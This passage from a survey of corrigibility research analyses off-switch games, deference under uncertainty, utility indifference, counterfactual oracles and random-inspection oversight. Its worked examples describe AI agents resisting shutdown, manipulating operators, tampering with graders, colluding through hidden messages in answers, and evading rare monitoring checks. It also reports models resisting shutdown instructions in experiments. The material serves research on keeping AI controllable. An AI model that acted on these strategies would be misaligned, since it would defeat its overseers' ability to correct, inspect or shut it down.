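Some proposals for making an AI accept correction similarly depend on its uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to approve it or press the off switch. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

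Neth illustrates the model with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

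As Rob learns more about Alice, the benefit of asking her shrinks, and a smaller chance of error is enough to cancel it. Neth adds a small chance that Alice's answer is wrong, because Rob mishears her or she misjudges what she wants. The last column below gives the error rate above which Rob does better by booking without asking. The second row is Neth's case, and the others follow from the same calculation.

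| Range of values Rob considers | Book at once | Ask first | Error rate that ends deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Rob might still be willing to listen to Alice. In the second case, with a 2% error rate, hearing her answer does no harm, but Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to collect information from people, but that is not a reason to obey them.

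*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Designers could try to preserve this uncertainty by making the robot treat its evidence as unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that, beyond a certain point, this made the robot more inclined to wait but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

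Deference also depends on who knows more about the situation. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an AI never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows, and can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. They also found cases between these extremes where an AI with less information defers less, so keeping the AI ignorant isn't a reliable way to make it defer.

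An agent that expects to learn a great deal may stop deferring before it has done so. *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as an obstacle to any scheme based on moral uncertainty. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI thinks that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. If it makes half of each, it expects half the possible value. It will prefer to let people switch it off and pursue what they really want if it expects that to achieve more than half. But it could also refuse to be switched off, find out which product people want, and make only that. This achieves nearly all the possible value, so the AI resists being switched off even before it knows what people want.

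Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its starting beliefs gave the true one a probability of zero. He added that a goal capturing 99.9% of what people value would probably still serve them far better than their own unaided efforts. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen while it is still unsure. From then on it maximises the average of the remaining candidate utility functions, which is itself a single fixed utility function. Astral Codex Ten identifies the central question as whether an AI's model of human values could be wrong in a way no evidence would correct.

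### When the true values are not on the list

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs small games in which this happens. An AI can take a cautious action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It is still unsure about θ, but it now values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. In the 5% of cases where the AI has the error and θ is 1, the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the person can ever gain, so the game has a negative expected value whatever orders they give.

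A shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty AI treats it as evidence about θ, and shutting down is worth 0, which is less than either 2 or 54. Carey then tries several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code the AI to obey the command, the person can order the cautious action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average.
- If the AI can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the command, it takes that route, and the game has a negative value again.
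- If shutting down earns a large reward, an AI without the error shuts itself down too, and the person gets nothing.
- If shutting down earns exactly what the AI would otherwise expect at that point, the result depends on the detour. The AI accepts shutdown if the detour costs slightly more, but avoids it if the detour gains slightly, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

The theorems about deference assume that the AI draws correct conclusions from its evidence, so they don't cover these games. The faulty AI is uncertain, but the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers.

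Defenders of the approach can reply that a well-specified agent would be right to stop deferring. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, point out that a self-driving car should defer to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving. They prove that if a robot has a correct model, infers what a person wants from their orders and acts on its best estimate, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. In their simulations the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

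Milli and colleagues accept that this depends on the robot's model. A robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant considerations obeys more. They propose a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model would have predicted each one. If the predictions fail, the robot keeps obeying. Carey describes an AI that would pass this check and still go wrong because it can't tell a good action from a bad one. When the person repeatedly chooses the good action, the AI's predictions appear perfect, and after the trial it repeatedly does the bad one.

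Neth objects that the reply moves the difficulty to the AI's starting beliefs. Uncertainty was meant to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, but specifying the right starting beliefs about those values is presumably just as hard. Neth uses Russell's example of an AI whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would approve, and thinks they might answer wrongly, it will go ahead without asking.

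Operators can't tell from an AI's confidence whether it is well specified, because a badly specified AI can also become confident as evidence accumulates. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that works even if the AI's beliefs, goals or categories contain serious errors. The rest of the AI would need some small incentive to keep the module, and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within the same framework, but doesn't provide one.

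## Can rare events make an agent care only about chosen cases?

An agent's weights change with its evidence, but a designer can decide in advance which cases count at all. If the agent's utility is constant except when some very unlikely event occurs, the agent plans only for that event. The event's small probability scales every difference in expected utility between policies by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

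### Why the probability drops out

Let X be an event with probability r that the agent can't affect. The agent's utility is a constant C if X doesn't happen and u if it does. The expected utility of a policy π is

(1 − r) × C + r × V(π),

where V(π) is the expected value of u under the policy given X. The first term is the same for every policy, so one policy beats another by r times the difference in V. Suppose r is one in a million, and that in X a careful plan scores 0.8 and a careless one 0.3. The careful plan leads by only half a millionth, but a maximiser chooses it just as surely as if X were certain.

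Tiny weights on D were dangerous for the same reason when plans tied on S. Here, however, the designer deliberately makes plans tie in every case except the chosen one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent whose reward is fixed whenever some event happens behaves exactly like an agent that thinks the event is impossible, provided it can't affect the event's probability. For example, if its reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet can't lower its reward.

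The main example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are old enough, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times in three. The robot loses a point if it asks for ID. A person also checks 1% of guests at random, corrects any wristband mistake and takes a point from the robot for it. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses a point for serving a guest without one.

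The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband. This earns it an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.5 if it judges guests honestly. Suppose the designer counts the robot's rewards only for the one guest in 100 whom a person checks. For these guests, extra wristbands bring no extra sales because the checker removes them. The robot then gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, whether or not they are checked.

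However, the robot's policy suits only the guests who get checked. A third of the guests who look old enough are under age, and nobody removes their wristbands in the 99% of cases without a check. The robot ignores this because those cases don't count towards its utility.

The method also requires utility to be exactly constant outside X. Suppose training leaves a weight e on a dangerous objective D that counts in every case, while the safe objective S counts only in X and has a margin of m there. Averaged over all cases, the margin of S is only r × m, so the earlier limit on e becomes

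e < (r × m) / (r × m + R).

With m = 0.1 and R = 1, the largest tolerable weight on D is 1 in 11 if S always counts. If S counts only in a one-in-a-million event, it is about 1 in 10 million. A rare event can fully determine what an agent does if the agent has no other goals, but even a very small weight on another goal can override it.

### A die that controls the button

Jessica Taylor applies the trick to the shutdown problem. As before, the agent should maximise U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. People can press it only at one set time. Taylor adds a hidden three-sided die:

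- With probability r, it blocks the button, which then stays up however hard anyone pushes.
- With probability r, it presses the button automatically.
- Otherwise it does nothing, and the button works normally.

The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is half of U_N if the die blocks the button, half of U_S if the die presses it, and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is therefore

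r × [½ × V_N(π) + ½ × V_S(π)],

where V_N is the expected value of U_N given that the die blocks the button, and V_S is the expected value of U_S given that the die presses it. The factor r makes no difference, so until the set time the agent maximises the average of the two. It gathers resources that would help with either goal and delays important decisions until it has seen the button.

If the button then goes down, the agent maximises U_S. A person almost certainly pressed it, but the only remaining case the agent cares about is the one where the die did. If the button stays up, the agent maximises U_N. The operators can therefore control the agent by pressing the button.

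The agent has no reason to interfere with the button, because the die determines the button's position in both cases that affect the agent's utility. In the earlier shutdown example, manipulation reduced the value of normal operation from 10 to 9, and the agent left the button alone only for a narrow range of c, the value of shutting down. Under Taylor's utility function, leaving the button alone is worth r × (10 + c)/2 and manipulation is worth r × (9 + c)/2, so the agent leaves it alone whatever c is.

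The two halves could also have unequal weights. Putting nearly all the weight on U_N gives a variant of utility indifference, in which the agent neglects what happens after the button is pressed. With equal weights, the agent on the building site would give up a thousandth of a unit of U_N to make its machines stop when the button is pressed, because machines that kept running would score very badly when a die roll triggered it.

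Taylor found two problems with the construction. The first is that the agent makes bad bets. In the cases the agent cares about, the button's position doesn't depend on whether anyone is pushing it. Suppose an operator is about to push the button, and an outsider offers a bet that wins the agent 2 units of resources if the button stays up and loses it 1 unit if the button goes down. If resources are equally useful under both utility functions, the agent values the bet at half of 2 minus half of 1, and accepts. But the button nearly always goes down when somebody pushes it, so the agent nearly always loses.

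The other problem, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is that the agent tries to prevent people from resisting it. If the operators push the button and it fails, they will try to stop the agent some other way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they will push it, and that if it fails they will cut the power, reducing U_N from 10 to 2. The expected value of U_N when the die blocks the button is then 6. The agent could manipulate the operators beforehand so that they would never cut the power, which would lower each function by 1. U_N would then be 9 instead of 6 when the die blocks the button, and U_S would be 1 lower when the die presses it, so the agent would gain 1 on average.

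The agent therefore manipulates its operators in every case, including the overwhelmingly likely one where the button works. Designers could tell the operators not to try anything else if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

Taylor says both problems arise because the agent neglects the probable case. In that case, pushing the button makes it go down, so the bet is bad and the operators don't need to cut the power. But the agent cares only about the cases where the button doesn't respond to what people do, so it plans as if pushing the button has no effect. Taylor was unsure whether any form of utility indifference could avoid this.

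### Oracles with hidden answers

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It can still change the world, because people act on its answers. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that predicts stock prices. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, and their trades move prices in the predicted direction. Either prediction would be accurate, so a reward for accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle makes.

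Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read what it writes. They assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. With a small probability, an erasure event E hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the true value F, compares it with the oracle's answer o and gives a reward. Otherwise the oracle gets 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

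I_E × score(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle maximises its expected score by giving its true expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If a company is equally likely to earn 10 or 20, answering 15 has an expected score of −25, while answering 10 or 20 has an expected score of −50.

The probability of erasure scales every answer's expected reward equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The oracle answers with the value of F it expects if nobody reads the answer. A message that persuaded people to release the oracle would earn it no reward, because people see the message only when the reward is 0.

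*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the design as alternating between a "read mode", in which the answer affects the world but the reward is always 0, and a "reward mode", in which the answer earns a reward but nobody reads it. The oracle therefore can't gain by influencing people in either mode. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model the agent uses for planning, so its users don't lose any real answers.

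Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on the ones people read. For example, the network correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction, but the company earned 7.8 when people saw it.

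This kind of error can be useful. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks want to use the prediction to stop it from coming true. An oracle might predict that there will be 12 accidents if nobody reads its answer, and the warning might help people reduce the number to 3.

### Asking a person one time in 100,000

Christiano proposes a similar method, which he calls a human in the counterfactual loop, for supervising systems that make too many decisions for people to review. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it flips a coin that lands heads 0.001% of the time. If the coin lands heads, a person considers the decision and gives feedback. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts the feedback it would get after heads and uses that prediction in its decision. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult people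 about ten times.

For example, a trading system that buys anything likely to be worth more tomorrow might buy an asset that a court is about to freeze, or one that would be unethical to buy. A system that predicted a person's objections could avoid these purchases without waiting for a review. The person can also take much longer over each decision than a normal review would allow.

Christiano argues for keeping the chance of heads above zero because people need practice at reviewing decisions and the system needs examples of their judgements. If the system predicts those judgements well, it fails only in ways that human oversight would also have allowed, but if it predicts them badly, it may do things that a person would have stopped. The method also doesn't stop a system with the goal of removing human oversight.

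*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) explains how both ideas work in machine learning. The system answers first, and then a random draw decides whether the case is used for training. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave well only in training. People or machines must produce the correct answer for each training case without influence from the system, and training must continue as long as people use it.

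In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine, which a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with. Christiano replied that standard training methods wouldn't favour tampering, so the problem is whether training produces a system with the intended goal. Wei Dai came to think the intended goal is rather unnatural. The oracle would have to minimise its error while acting as if it couldn't influence the correct answer, even if it could do so by breaking out of its box.

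### Answers about the wrong world

Because the oracle's reward counts only when its answer is erased, whatever controls those cases can influence the answers people read in the rest. Wei Dai describes an oracle that expects a hostile government or AI to take control of its reward. If an erasure happened, that party would decide which answer earned the most, so the oracle has a reason to give the answer that party would favour. One precaution is to ask only about the next few minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to seize control.

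Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it no longer describes the actual world once somebody does. The alternative is to ask for an answer that will still be true after people have read it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the company that would earn 6 without a prediction has exactly one such answer, 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But other questions have several. Heitzig imagines a founder whose investors respond to a prediction of her startup's success, so that a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would each be correct if announced. An oracle that chose between these would be deciding her startup's chance of success.

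Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of answers, determined by a rule that leaves it no choice. Under certain conditions, the set is a range. One end is what would happen without any information, and the other is the self-fulfilling answer that people would reach by starting there and repeatedly updating the prediction. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5, provided that people's reaction to a range fell between their lowest and highest reactions to the individual numbers in it.

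Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take an approach that doesn't need erasures. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. It can still predict those effects by treating an announced answer as set by an outside party. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate software chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. They argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but this depends on dangerous predictors being rare and on training not favouring them by accident.

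### When there is more than one oracle

Erasing an answer may not keep its information hidden, because people who need the answer may ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world where people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably repeat or rephrase erased questions anyway.

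The same thing can happen if two companies each have an oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind both asking about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. Suppose both predict the profit of the company that would earn 6 without a prediction. If one predicts 6, the profit will be 7.8, so the other should predict 7.8. The first should then predict 8.88, and so on. The two answers agree only at about 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was meant to avoid.

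Two oracles might also cooperate against their users. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong imagines that each oracle's answer hides a design for a dangerous AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure, then when the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second's 99% of the time. They might build the AI it describes, which would make the first oracle's answer come true. Each oracle loses almost no reward by hiding the design, because it can use the least significant digits of its answer. Armstrong says whether this would happen depends on the oracles' decision theories and incentives, and on the precautions people take.

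A commenter argues that the oracles could produce such messages without intending to cooperate. Suppose one predicts stock prices and the other crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. If the stock prices encode a dangerous AI, that AI could manipulate farming so that the crop yields encode it too. Each prediction would then be accurate given the other.

The commenter suggests that each oracle should assume that every process with the same logical structure as its own, including any simulation of it, outputs nothing. The other oracle would then have nothing to cooperate with. But it is hard to specify which processes share that structure. Another remedy is to erase every oracle's answer at once, based on a single random draw. Nobody would then read any oracle's answer in the cases the oracles care about, but all developers would have to share the draw.

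Rubi and Johannes consider asking each oracle to predict what would happen in a world where oracles can't exist. This would prevent these interactions, but that world might be too different from ours for the predictions to be useful. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this, because developers can hide an answer but can't create training cases in a world without oracles.

### Larger penalties for rarer checks

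In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders uses rare events to punish misbehaviour that is hard to detect. In one example, an AI writes a critical analysis using books from a library. Its supervisor wants original work but can compare the analysis with only a few of the books. Saunders proposes checking a random selection and making the penalty for plagiarism inversely proportional to the chance of detecting it. Jeremy Bentham recommended the same principle for criminal punishment.

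Let g be the AI's gain from plagiarism and d the chance of detection. If the AI keeps the gain even when caught, plagiarism lowers its expected utility when d times the penalty is greater than g, so the penalty must be greater than g/d to deter it. Suppose g is 0.1, the library has 10,000 books, and the AI would copy from one of them.

| Books checked | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
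|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

If the AI's utility is bounded, there is a largest possible penalty, B, and the method works only if

d > g/B.

With g at 0.1 and B at 1, the supervisor has to check more than 1,000 books. If detection also cancels the gain, the condition becomes d > g/(g + B), which is almost the same when g is much smaller than B. Without the bound, the supervisor could set any penalty it needed, but tiny probabilities of enormous penalties would also control the AI's behaviour.

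The oracle's designers didn't need large penalties, because its reward was 0 whenever people read its answer. Saunders's AI keeps its gain whenever nobody catches it, so a rare penalty has to outweigh a gain that it nearly always gets. A supervisor could instead read the whole library for one analysis in 1,000, chosen at random after the AI had finished, and reward the AI only for those analyses. The supervisor would still read an average of ten books per analysis, but any loss of reward for plagiarism would deter it. However, if plagiarism also gave the AI something it valued in every case, such as saved computing power, the limit would apply again.

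Saunders's method has other side effects when the AI is unsure whether its work would break the rules. The AI might avoid writing about Shakespeare, even if that was the most useful topic, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it could repeat one by accident. It would also prefer actions where any violations would be harder to detect. The supervisor also has to estimate the chance of detection. Saunders suggests using a low estimate, which makes the penalty larger than necessary but still deters any violation the AI knows about.

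Saunders also suggests using the method to stop an AI from disconnecting its shutdown button. The supervisor shuts the AI down at a random time and inspects its memory for plans to disconnect the button or hide information. This works only if the AI starts in a safe and transparent state and any attempt to leave that state is detectable.

Suppose such an attempt leaves evidence in the AI's memory for one second, and the supervisor inspects the memory at one random second of the day. The chance of detection is 1 in 86,400. If the AI's utility runs from 0 to 1, honest work scores 0.9 and disconnecting the button scores 1, then g is 0.1 and B is 0.9. Even if detection cancels the gain, its chance must be above 10% to deter the AI, so the evidence would have to last more than 2.4 hours. If disconnecting the button also let the AI prevent the inspection, only the time before it succeeded would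 count.

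## Can the two objectives be combined without a weighted sum?

Compensation, penalties and rare events change what the two objectives measure, but the agent still maximises a weighted sum of them. Designers could also combine the objectives in another way. By Harsanyi's theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility and follows every ranking the two objectives share is maximising a weighted sum, so any alternative has to give up part of expected utility theory. Some proposals give one objective strict priority. Others let either objective rule out a plan, or leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

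### A strict order of priority

A lexicographic ordering uses D only to break exact ties on S. No gain in D can make up for even the slightest loss on S, so even an unbounded D is harmless if every policy that scores highest on S is safe.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an order of priority to design an agent that accepts correction. The paper first proves that, for agents that maximise the discounted total of a single reward, no reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' shutdown criteria across every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, shutting down earns 0 from then on, tampering permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward, and some catastrophes earn a positive reward although people consider them terrible.

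Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, tampering gives 3 per step, and the agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. Carrying on as normal is then worth at most 10, tampering about 27, and shutting down 0.

Nayebi's own agent has five objectives, with the most important first:

1. Deference: the agent scores 1 if it proposes an action and waits for a person's approval, and −1 if it disables the off switch and acts, or switches itself off.
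2. Switch access: it loses points for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it scores 1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: it loses points for side effects, which the design measures by how far an action changes the prospects of a range of other goals.
5. Task: it scores between −B and B for ordinary usefulness.

Nayebi considers one round of an off-switch game in which an agent and a person each see only part of the situation. Nayebi proves that the agent's best policy is to wait for approval whenever it can, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid side effects. Within those limits, the agent does the task as well as possible.

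In the earlier off-switch games, an AI's deference depended on its uncertainty and on people's reliability. Nayebi's agent defers because waiting itself earns the most points, so it still defers when it is confident or when people make mistakes. The drawback is that it also waits for approval when the person's judgement is worthless. Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully correctable and still do harm on average. To guarantee that the agent's expected task score isn't negative, the person must switch it off whenever that has a better expected result than letting it act, and switching it off must not itself be harmful on average.

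### Imitating priority with large weights

Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but the formula is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights, so the agent still maximises a single number. This doesn't contradict the negative result, because the new number includes a direct score for deference, and the game ends before the agent could collect a tampered reward.

The required gaps follow from the same reasoning as the earlier limit on D. Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights on the five objectives, and suppose a side effect costs c points of caution. The side effect lowers the agent's total by α₄ × c. In return, the agent can gain at most the full range of the task objective, which is 2B, so its total can rise by at most α₅ × 2B. It avoids the side effect if

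α₄ × c > α₅ × 2B.

Here c is the safety margin and 2B is the range of the dangerous objective. As before, no weight is large enough if the task has no upper limit.

Deference needs a larger weight because more objectives could count against it. Waiting instead of acting alone gains 2α₁. At worst it loses 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on caution and 2B × α₅ on the task. Dividing by two gives the condition

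α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B × α₅.

With B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions, and the task has 1/101 of the total weight. If the agent must also avoid side effects with a penalty of only 0.001 points, the task's share falls to about 1/9,000. If side effects can be arbitrarily small, no finite weights rule out all of them. A weighted sum can therefore imitate strict priority if differences on the higher objectives can't be arbitrarily small and the lower objectives are bounded.

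A trained agent would learn these objectives imperfectly. Nayebi proves that its probability of acting without approval, lying or causing side effects is at most C × ε. ε is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in its learned utility function. C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow beyond the required minimum. With weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, C is about 11. For the bound to guarantee a failure probability below 1%, the learned utility must never be wrong by more than about 0.0002, on a scale that runs from −101 to 57.

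Wider gaps between the weights make this much easier. If designers multiply the four safety weights by 10, the tolerable error grows about 120 times, while the scale grows only about 10 times. The task then has about a thousandth of the weight.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents, and again limits the probability of failure. No general procedure can determine whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever break the rules, but auditors can check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

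### When tiny risks override everything

The main objection to strict priority is that a tiny difference on the first objective outweighs any benefit on the second. Suppose S is the probability that the laboratory robot avoids a safety breach, and D is the amount of product it makes. If S has strict priority, the robot will give up any amount of product for a tiny increase in S.

| Policy | Chance of a breach | Product |
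|---|---|---|
| Leave everything switched off | 1 in a billion | None |
| Approved procedure | 2 in a billion | 100 grams |

With strict priority for S, the robot leaves everything switched off, even if the product is a cure for cancer. Almost any action changes the chance of a breach at least slightly, so actions rarely tie exactly on S, and D would hardly ever affect the robot's choices.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to get a coffee.

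Strict priority can also lead an agent to take drastic action. A robot designed to put preventing breaches above everything else might take over the site to reduce their probability from two in a billion to one in a billion, just as the AI with the goal of one pink car might use vast resources to make sure of it. In that case, S would not be a safe objective, and giving it priority would make things worse.

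One response is to have the robot treat two plans as tied on safety if their risks differ by less than one in a million. It will then accept an extra risk of one in two million for slightly more product, and then another. After two million such steps, a breach is certain. The robot prefers each new plan to the last, although it would reject the final plan in a direct comparison with the first.

A fixed limit avoids this problem. For example, the robot could treat every plan with a risk below one in a million as safe enough, and choose among those plans by D. But it would then accept a risk close to that limit whenever more risk brought more product.

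### Why a finite bonus for obedience may not be enough

Benavoli and colleagues nevertheless defend strict priority for one instruction, the command to shut down. They argue that safe agents need non-Archimedean preferences, in which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one.

In their model, each of the agent's options combines a task with a decision to shut down or keep running. They assume that the value of obeying a shutdown command doesn't depend on the task, and that the value of the task doesn't depend on the command. The utility function is then the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. The agent obeys in every case only if the shutdown term depends on what the person has asked for and the bonus for obeying is larger than any possible gain on the task.

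A finite bonus for obeying works for one task but can fail for many. Suppose each task is worth up to 1 and obeying is worth 10. An agent that can complete 11 more tasks by ignoring the command could gain up to 11 and lose only 10. The bonus must grow with the number of tasks, which may be unlimited. An infinite bonus would also fail, because every obedient option would have infinite utility and the agent couldn't choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use two separate scores. The agent compares options by obedience first, and by the total value of its tasks only if they tie on obedience.

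This argument shows that strict priority is necessary only if the total value of the tasks is unbounded. If the total levels off at 100, a bonus of 101 is enough however many tasks there are.

The shutdown command also partly avoids the objection about tiny risks. In the model, the agent either shuts down or doesn't, so all options in which it obeys tie exactly, and it can still choose the best task. But if one way of working made the agent slightly more likely to miss a command, the tie would disappear. Benavoli and colleagues reply that the command is unusually clear and its consequences are manageable. For example, when an airliner's autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot can take over. They consider strict priority much harder to apply to vaguer instructions.

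They also point out that an agent may not learn the right priority from examples of people's choices. If the training data don't record whether anyone had asked for a shutdown, and people chose shutdown in most examples, the agent learns to prefer shutdown even when nobody wants it. They recommend building in the priority and having the agent learn only the value of tasks, but leave the implementation to future work. Their model also leaves out time, so it doesn't cover an agent that accepts a loss now so that it can manipulate its button later.

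Current language models don't reliably put higher-level instructions first. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models were instructed to allow shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put instructions that should take precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

### Giving each objective a veto

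Another approach gives each objective to a separate subagent and requires the two subagents to agree on an action. John Wentworth and David Lorell propose an agent of this kind for the shutdown problem. One subagent maximises the normal utility function U_N and assumes that nobody will press the shutdown button. The other maximises the shutdown function U_S and assumes that somebody will. If they can't agree, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

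Each subagent reasons as if something outside the world had fixed the button's position, so neither has a reason to influence it. Each is also certain that it knows the position, so both agree that whichever is right will control the agent afterwards. Before the button's position is known, every action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. Wentworth and Lorell hope that this will stop the agent from creating successors that ignore the button, because the shutdown subagent would veto them.

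Whether it does so depends on the default. For the agent that writes software for machines on a building site, suppose machines that ignore the button score 10 on U_N and 1 on U_S, machines that obey it score 9.999 on U_N and 9 on U_S, and doing nothing scores 0 on U_N.

| Score of doing nothing on U_S | Machines that both subagents accept |
|---|---|
| 9.5 | Neither kind |
| 5 | Only those that obey |
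| 0 | Both kinds |

In the first case, the agent never does anything useful. In the last case, the subagents have to bargain, and the agent may build machines that ignore the button. One commenter on the proposal thought that choosing the right default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. Wentworth and Lorell agree that the shutdown subagent must be able to do better than the default, since it would otherwise veto everything.

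A veto also can't prevent a harm that neither objective penalises. If switching off were the laboratory robot's default, both subagents would vote to commandeer the site, because that scores higher than switching off on both objectives.

Other objections concern how the subagents would treat each other. Each has a reason to disable the other before anyone presses the button, because that would remove the other's veto. If one became much more intelligent, it might outmanoeuvre the other. Either could also threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share of what they achieved together. The unsolved problems that Wentworth and Lorell list include how to keep a subagent from breaking out and acting alone, and how to divide bargaining power.

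Like Jessica Taylor's agent with the hidden die, this agent would also make losing bets about the button because of the false assumptions about it. Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that cares only about winning such bets, but wasn't sure whether this would create a new reason to influence the button.

The design also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working or the operators alive. If people can press the button at any time, the design needs a separate subagent for each possible time. A commenter worried that extending it to many kinds of instruction would require so many subagents that almost any plan would be vetoed by at least one of them.

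### Preferences that leave gaps

An agent's preferences are incomplete if it has no preference between two options and still has none when one is slightly improved. For example, a person may have no preference between being an accountant and being a clown, even after a small pay rise for one of the jobs. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems must at least recognise when people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

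Suppose a person has no fixed way to trade kindness against accuracy when comparing a kinder answer with a more accurate one. If developers make the person choose, the weights they give to kindness and accuracy may vary between occasions, and their choice may change as a result. An AI that assumes complete preferences will treat these reversals as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if such an AI also has no uncertainty about what the person wants, deferring is never its best option. It therefore stops deferring to the person, even though the reversals were not mistakes.

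Their remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options. The AI then keeps a separate score for each thing the person values, and treats one action as better than another only if it dominates the other on those scores. If the person makes no mistakes, no other action ever dominates deferring to them. But when the scores conflict, the AI has no basis for deciding on its own.

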